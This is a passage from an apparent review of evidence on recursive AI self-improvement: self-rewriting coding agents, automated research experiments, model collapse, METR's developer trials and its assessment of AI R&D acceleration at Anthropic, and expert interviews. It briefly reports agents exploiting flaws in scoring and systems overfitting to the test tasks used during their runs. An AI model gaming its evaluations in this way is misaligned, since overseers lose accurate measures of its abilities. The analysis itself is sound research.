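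Later systems start from stronger models and learn more from each failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its failures on two tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's, before it changes its code. After 24 rewrites, an open model's score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to about 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people checked for unsolvable tasks, the method raised the score only from 68.3% to 78.3%. A new scaffold can produce large gains only if the model could already do most of the work and the old scaffold hindered it, which was probably truer on Polyglot than on SWE-bench Verified.

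High scores can also come from adapting to the test. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than the original SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. The researchers' own system, ELITE, receives no task scores. In each round it writes seven different improvements to the same agent, reads the resulting code and combines the improvements that are compatible. The table shows the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

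| System | SWE-bench Pro (used during the runs) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that used the Pro tasks to choose between agents gained more than 26 points on those tasks and almost nothing on the others, so they had mostly got better at 60 particular problems. ELITE's gains carried over better but still shrank to between 5 and 9 points. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, by contrast, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled its score on Polyglot. Newer models may need less help from a scaffold, which would leave fewer general improvements to find.

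### Whether gains grow over successive rounds

Ren and colleagues followed one ELITE run in detail. The initial agent solved 36 of the 60 tasks. The first accepted update raised this to 49, and four more updates raised it to 52, with two setbacks along the way. Gains slowed even relative to the number of unsolved tasks, since the first update eliminated 13 of 24 failures and the next four together eliminated 3 of 11. In another run, which started from a different agent with Claude Opus 5.5 as its model, most of the gain came after the first update. That agent solved 43 tasks at the start, 44 after the first accepted update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth. A difference of one or two tasks could be luck, so neither run provides much evidence about the general pattern.

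*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. Over eight days, the system, AIDE², tested 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

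Chance alone could account for some of the seven records in a row. If 100 agents received random grades from the same distribution, about four after the first would be expected to beat every earlier agent. Such records would become rarer over time as the best grade became harder to beat. Better evidence of progress is that the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on each of four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites. On another set of tasks, it exploited flaws in the scoring in 32% of cases, down from 55% at the start.

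In the eight-day run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents never used their new abilities on the next rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which the best agent from the first 50 steps rewrote itself for another 50. They ran this three times, and for comparison had the human-built agent rewrite the same starting agent three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final range after about 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. This comparison matters most for an intelligence explosion, but they judged that repeating it often enough to get a clear answer would cost too much.

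In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result by letting the system rewrite its own procedure for making improvements. They first ran it on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to walk. They then froze the improved procedure and ran it for 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. It typically raised the score from 0 to about 0.63, while the original procedure typically made no progress. During the earlier runs, the system had added a record of past results and a memory for ideas, which were also useful for the new task.

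This shows that a program can get better at improving programs, but two details make the result less dramatic. The starting score was 0 partly because the first agent did not give its answers in the required form. When the system could keep rewriting its procedure for 200 rounds, it scored 0.64 starting from the improved procedure and 0.61 starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The improved procedure seems to have produced faster progress towards much the same level. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

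### Speeding up code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves other programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster. Google uses that routine to train Gemini, so the total training time fell by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, and no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

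AlphaEvolve completed one cycle of the feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up the training of its successors. But as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out, AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays fixed. A success improves the next search only if it leads to a better Gemini model, and a 1% saving in training time contributes very little to that.

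Anthropic gives a similar task to every new model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

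This is a large improvement in an ability that AI research uses, but it does not mean that Anthropic's research became 52 times faster. The result depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains large models, so it has much less room for improvement. Faster code also does not speed up the rest of the work. If such code accounts for a fifth of a project's time, making it 52 times faster speeds up the whole project only 1.24 times.

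Every model also starts from the same slow code, so the improvements don't build on one another. The test compares the models' skill at one job and doesn't measure whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

### Automated research on small models

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that runs experiments on a language model without supervision. According to Garry's List, it consists of three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second contains about 630 lines of code for the model and its training, which an AI agent can edit freely. The third contains a person's description of the research strategy. The agent changes the code, trains the model briefly and keeps the change if the model predicts text better.

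In one run, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. Most of them adjusted existing settings, such as how fast the model learns and how much text it processes at once. Fortune (2026) reports that in a longer run, the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, they shortened training by 11%.

The larger model was an entry in a public contest to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 in the shortest time. According to Mintlify, entries must beat GPT-2's score on a set of benchmarks, using changes that work for models of different sizes. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports training times of 2.02 hours before the agent's changes and 1.80 hours after. In a similar contest with a different GPT-2 program, people had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by May 2025, in 21 steps that each made training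 about 14% faster on average. In two days, the agent achieved roughly as much as one of those steps, on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

Autoresearch could try so many ideas because each test took only minutes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that most self-improving systems depend on feedback that takes little time or compute, whereas testing a single proposal for developing a language model takes a full training run. Its method trains an AI to propose improvements, using a second model's predictions of how much each would help. A small number of real training runs keep those predictions accurate. If such predictions also held for much larger models, they would ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

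*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI researchers more freedom by letting them both retrain a small language model and rewrite its scaffold. Five leading models each had 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 worth of help from a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, closing 83% of the gap between the starting system and a reference system with a professionally trained model. In runs that made progress, the first version the AI researcher submitted for testing typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest single improvement in 25 of 28 runs. In the longest run, which tested 16 versions, performance improved quickly at first, but only two versions in the long stretch that followed beat the previous best.

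One reason was that improvements interfered with one another. In one of Astra's runs, the small model solved five more tasks after training than the untrained version did. After Astra rewrote the scaffold, the same trained model solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one, and Astra had to train it again before it solved four more. Some of the later work therefore went into recovering earlier gains.

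The AI researchers also differed in how they responded to failure. When training didn't help, Qwen3.8-max produced more training data and tried again, while Astra stopped training after a single comparison and worked on the scaffold instead. On difficult programming tasks, Astra submitted the untrained model every time. Better judgement clearly led to better results, but none of the five could improve its own judgement during the experiment. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured how well AI can repeatedly improve another system. An intelligence explosion requires that ability, but this experiment could not have started one.

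The most open-ended of these experiments is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents running on Claude investigated how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, proposing ideas, running tests and sharing their findings with one another. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents also worked many more hours than the two researchers, so the result is better evidence of what cheap, plentiful labour can achieve than of the quality of each hour's work.

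### Training on a model's own output

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed how model collapse develops when AI learns from text that AI wrote. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text written by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

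Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained why old data makes such a difference. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If the output is instead added to all the earlier data, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the error after the first, which is always less than 1.65 times. The researchers found the same contrast in language models. AI companies can keep their old data, so model collapse is not a strong argument that recursive self-improvement must fail.

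To improve a model as well as avoid collapse, training has to favour good output over bad. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups of agents train mainly on results they have accepted themselves. A new generation replaces the old one only if it does better on fresh tasks by a clear margin. On one benchmark, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, which a generation with no real advantage would reach about one time in twenty. Over twenty rounds without any real progress, the chance of at least one apparent success would therefore be 64%. The paper also warns that each generation may learn less than the one before.

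Checking is especially difficult when one model does everything. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) uses the same model to do the work, improve the system and judge the results, and warns that such a loop can reinforce its own mistakes. To counter this, the paper has several copies of the model work together and trains the model on their joint results. This helped, but the paper leaves to future work the problem of making each cycle's gains arrive faster.

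### Developers with and without AI

Most AI research still involves people, so it also matters how much AI speeds them up. METR tested this on experienced programmers in early 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

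In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

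The slowdown had apparently turned into a speed-up, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

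Leaving out a few tasks can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens four of them to nine hours and the fifth to one hour. If the developer submits only the first four, the measured saving is 10%, but the saving on all five is 26%. To allow for the missing tasks and developers, an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used assumptions that deliberately favoured AI and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

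The second trial is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helped in late 2025, and neither trial covers the agents of late 2026. The more lasting result, from the first trial, is that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. This is a reason for caution about the productivity gains that employees of AI companies report. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. These would reduce the selection problem, but fixed tasks would be less like the work developers choose for themselves.

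### What a fixed model leaves out

In most of the self-rewriting experiments, the model stays the same while the software around it changes. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that improvement under this setup must eventually reach a ceiling, but that the gains need not shrink steadily before then. An agent that can only choose from a fixed set of changes will use up the good ones. But an agent that builds itself a new tool may be able to make changes it couldn't make before, so its progress could speed up for a while. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it.

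A loop with a fixed model can show whether an AI system can find useful changes, whether those changes help with other tasks, and whether the improved system is better at finding the next ones. An intelligence explosion would require all three. But a slowdown in such a loop does not mean the full loop would slow down too, because a new model can make better use of the same scaffold. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench sample. Ren and colleagues used the same simple scaffold with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and solved 64% of a similar sample. That gain was larger than the one achieved by two weeks of rewriting with the old model.

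Rapid gains in a short loop would not settle the question either, because such loops may soon run out of things to improve, as Ord pointed out. Researchers could learn more by training a new model in every generation, letting that model direct the next round, and measuring each generation's gain on fresh tasks with the same amount of compute. They could do this with small models, although the results might not hold for large ones. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and each generation takes months, so an experiment with enough generations to reveal a trend would take years.

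## Observation of AI companies: is AI already speeding up AI?

The largest AI companies already run the full feedback loop, in which each model helps to build the next. But there is no control group, such as a version of Anthropic that works without Claude, and staff, chips and training methods all change along with the models. Researchers therefore have to use company records and staff accounts to infer whether AI is speeding up AI development.

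### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company's coding agent came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

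Claude also needs less correction than before. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A second instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the increase is more informative than the 76% figure itself.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked only moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so these results do not show that Claude has better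 judgement than the researchers. The model might have done much worse at moments when the researcher was right.

OpenAI's evidence is similar. Its agents mostly carry out plans made by people, and the compute it uses for them has grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes a more concrete result from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6. The model launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check, and the improvement made text generation more than 15% more efficient. This shows AI doing useful work on AI, but it doesn't show whether the next 15% will be easier or harder to find.

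### From eight times the code to less than twice the speed

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what eight times as much code could mean for the pace of AI progress. His calculation has two steps:

1. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If researchers used to spend half their time on it, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model multiplies their output by the square root of 8, or 2.8.
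2. Research also needs compute, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa borrows a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. Labour that is 2.8 times as productive then makes research 1.77 times as fast.

The first step hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers will have moved most of their time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they will have spent most of their time coding, and a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough. Their total output rises 2.75-fold in the first case and 2.9-fold in the second.

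The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, experienced programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the true increase is about 4.4-fold, and research is only 1.5 times as fast. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate of 1.77 becomes 1.9. Kwa's own central estimate for researchers' output was about 2.5-fold. He chose the half share for coding by asking people what seemed reasonable, and he says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

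AI also makes it worth doing jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic had not thought the work worth that much of an engineer's time, so the speed-up was larger than the gain in value. Similarly, in a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing at most twice as much value.

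Surveys inside companies have further problems. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) goes beyond surveys. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 key employees. The records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

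The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and no change in the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026),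 the acceleration is harder to dismiss with the internal models included, but METR still considered its cause uncertain.

Based on all the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement, although Mowshowitz's summary calls it a confidence interval. METR got a separate range of 1.1 to 2.9 times by varying its analysis of the benchmark scores.

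METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including analysis of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

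Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, "much more than would be ideal" in METR's words. One reason to trust it is that METR does not accept payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Another is that METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so it was not looking to confirm an existing belief.

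Anthropic's private figures also suggest that AI is speeding up AI development. The company's public report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

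### How firm the doubling is

An index like the AECI has to convert test results into points. If one model solves half of a set of tasks and its successor solves three quarters, the number of points between them depends on how much harder the additional tasks are, which nobody can observe directly. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not include this uncertainty.

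Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later pace look more impressive. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Some of Anthropic's doubling may therefore come from catching up after a slow start. An index built from tasks with checkable answers can also rise because a company gets better at training for such tasks, without a matching improvement in open-ended research.

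METR also lists errors in the other direction. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI scores have sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

A single strong model can also be mistaken for a new trend. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it calculated that the model was about one point above the old trend line and that the more capable Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The old trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it. If later models had improved from there at the old rate, this would have been a one-time jump, but the newer internal models made a lasting change seem more likely.

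The latest public scores are also above the previous trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the public index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. At the rate of 14 points a year that had held since September 2024, a five-point gain would take more than four months.

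### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It also means that the contribution from better methods must have grown by a larger factor than the total did. Suppose larger training runs used to account for half of the yearly rise in AECI and better methods for the other half. If the contribution from compute stayed the same while the total grew 1.9-fold, the contribution from better methods must have grown 2.8-fold.

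However, better methods can come from people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas because AI did the work. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If the figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is close to Kwa's 1.77. But Kwa's figure describes an earlier quarter and rests on rough assumptions, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

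AI progress has sped up before without AI systems doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which was caused by a new technique, reasoning models. Acceleration alone is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop is speeding up progress.

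Anthropic's staff believe the effect of AI is far larger than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the gain in labour really were 12-fold, research would be 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, which requires only a 3.5-fold gain to double the speed of research. The staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the polls little weight.

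AI still mostly assisted people. METR found that it had not yet carried out any of the most important model-training work by itself, although staff described early signs of more autonomous contributions. This did not meet Favaro and Clark's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, but the feedback loop, with people still in it, appears to be much stronger than it was a year earlier.

### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

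Ramez Naam published his sceptical essay in September 2026, a few weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he gives several reasons to doubt that it soon will be.

Naam argues that real AI research is harder than the tasks on which AI looks impressive. OpenAI's figures on how often people had to step in during longer tasks support this. He also argues that large gains on particular tasks produce much smaller gains overall, as in Kwa's calculation, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress. Better AI may be necessary to stop progress from slowing down. If so, a company could automate much of its research and see no acceleration,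 because the extra work would only make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

METR's findings count against that last possibility, at least at Anthropic, where the pace is now well above what it was. They also weaken Naam's broader claim that no acceleration is visible. Exponential growth in training compute can explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up, because compute grew no faster than before. Other inputs did grow faster, including the number of agents at work, and more hiring may also have helped.

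METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within twelve months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted this analysis, so outsiders cannot compare it with Naam's.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength holds up better than his claim about acceleration. In the earlier model with growing compute, a loop too weak to sustain itself still made progress four and a half times as fast as without feedback, so such a loop could easily double the pace. Measuring the overall pace also doesn't show whether the loop meets the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, a 15% gain in research productivity for each ECI point, because that threshold concerns the gain from each further improvement. Naam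 says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Discoveries as an outside check

Companies can hide their training methods, but people publish software flaws, theorems and faster algorithms. If AI has become good at making discoveries, public records should show more of them. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected as many of these records as they could find.

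| What they counted | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws in the browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No acceleration |
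| Solving speed of the optimisation software Gurobi | 0.6% to 13% a year from 2022 to 2025 | No new annual result yet |

Recorded security flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but some of that rise may come from people spending much more on looking for them. Flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. In mathematics, AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists by August, though a doubling of papers does not mean that results have doubled. None of seven measures of algorithmic efficiency showed a clear acceleration.

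Dwarkesh Patel's case for automated AI research, discussed earlier, rests on AI's rapid progress in mathematics, though in April 2025 he had noted that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery. The months after METR's survey strengthened his case considerably. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists that METR had checked. The same month, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. Six human improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. The new result lowered it about fifty times as much. Three months earlier, METR had listed this series of improvements among those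 that showed no acceleration.

A flat record is therefore poor evidence that AI is about to fail in a field. The difficulty for Patel is that AI research differs from mathematics in more than how easily an answer can be checked. Two of METR's seven measures come from public contests to train small models as fast as possible. Each attempt takes minutes or less and a single number decides the winner, so results are about as easy to check as any in AI research. AI has set records in both contests, including a 23% cut in the training time of an image-recognition model, but its contributions have not been unusually large for these contests. Years of human effort may have left few improvements to find.

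The public record may also omit the companies' best work, because they have reasons to keep improvements in training secret. Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models, so outsiders who enter such contests may be using weaker research assistants than Anthropic's own staff. Secrecy would make progress in AI algorithms look slower than it is, but it would not have that effect for chess programs, where METR also found no acceleration.

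### Three explanations for the same doubling

Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 14 points in the year before AI began to help seriously with research, and by 27 points in the year after. The table shows three ways the index could change after that.

| Explanation | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing acceleration | 14 | 27 | 51 | 96 |
| Higher steady rate | 14 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
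| Temporary spurt | 14 | 27 | 18 | 14 |

All three fit the first year equally well, which is roughly the period METR could observe. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the ECI, so a constant number of points per year corresponds to exponential growth in the equivalent training compute. Only the first row grows faster. It could not last long, because by the third year its gain would equal a more than two-millionfold increase in training compute in twelve months.

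In the earlier model, a higher steady growth rate needs no unusual assumptions, only that compute keeps growing and the feedback is below the threshold. The growth rate can also rise for a few years because a faster-growing part of a system becomes a larger share of it. Todd found this pattern in AI companies' revenue. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026, although OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, where it would stop rising. As AI takes over more research, the growth rate of research could rise and level off in the same way.

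AI progress could speed up for a while, without total training compute growing any faster, if companies scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by adding 9% to the total. If reinforcement learning already uses half, another tenfold increase would require raising the total to 5.5 times its current level. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute.

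The next few generations of models should help separate these explanations, if people outside Anthropic learn when its staff started using each model. A second-year gain of 51 points would be easy to distinguish from one of 27. A gain of 18 would be harder to distinguish, because the nine-point difference is not much larger than Mythos Preview's lead, on its own, over the old trend. Results from other developers would also help, because a cause specific to Anthropic, such as a period of catching up, should not show up in every developer's results.

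Changes in the inputs matter just as much. If growth in compute slowed and the pace of progress fell in proportion, that would suggest a higher steady rate that depends on new chips. If the pace kept rising with the same staff and compute, the self-improvement loop would be close to sustaining itself. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to test this, but a shortage could show what happens when the supply grows more slowly.

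Shorter generation times would be another sign of a stronger loop. A generation time is how long it takes for a new model to start doing research, for that research to produce a better method, and for the method to be used in a successor. The dates on which models finish training are a poor measure of this. Anthropic completed its last three internal models a month or two apart, but if their development overlapped, the first may have contributed little to the third.

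Researchers could also watch whether AI begins to carry out major training work by itself, and whether each new model finds more improvements than the previous one with the same compute. Either change would strengthen the loop. Gains on open-ended research would be more informative than further gains on tasks with checkable answers.

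## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect

METR's records cover about a year at one company, so forecasts of what happens next depend partly on judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements through interviews and surveys, and some forecasters have published predictions with dates that anyone can check.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They spoke with each researcher for 40 to 60 minutes. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other firms or nonprofits.

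Twenty of the 25 participants in a study by Field and colleagues considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. These numbers don't measure how common such views are in the field, because only one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and many were invited because they already worked on the subject. Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus.

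The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from better coding to automated research. One argued that models had only recently learned to rank their own answers, and once they could do this well enough, human time would stop limiting progress. Another said people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false.

Academics more often expected major obstacles. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. A model that learns from typical examples may therefore be poor at recognising the exceptional ones. One professor, however, described AI research as an enormous search through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

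Participants also attributed the split to incentives. Believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, which have to impress investors. Academics are rewarded for criticism, and one PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their opinions independently. The company researchers know more about unreleased models, but that knowledge is much better evidence of what AI can do now than of how quickly ideas will get harder to find.

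How to interpret their answers also depends on which definition they heard. The paper defines an intelligence explosion in two ways, as producing exponential growth and as producing "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension. Someone who accepted the first definition might expect only growth with a steady doubling time.

### The AI Impacts surveys

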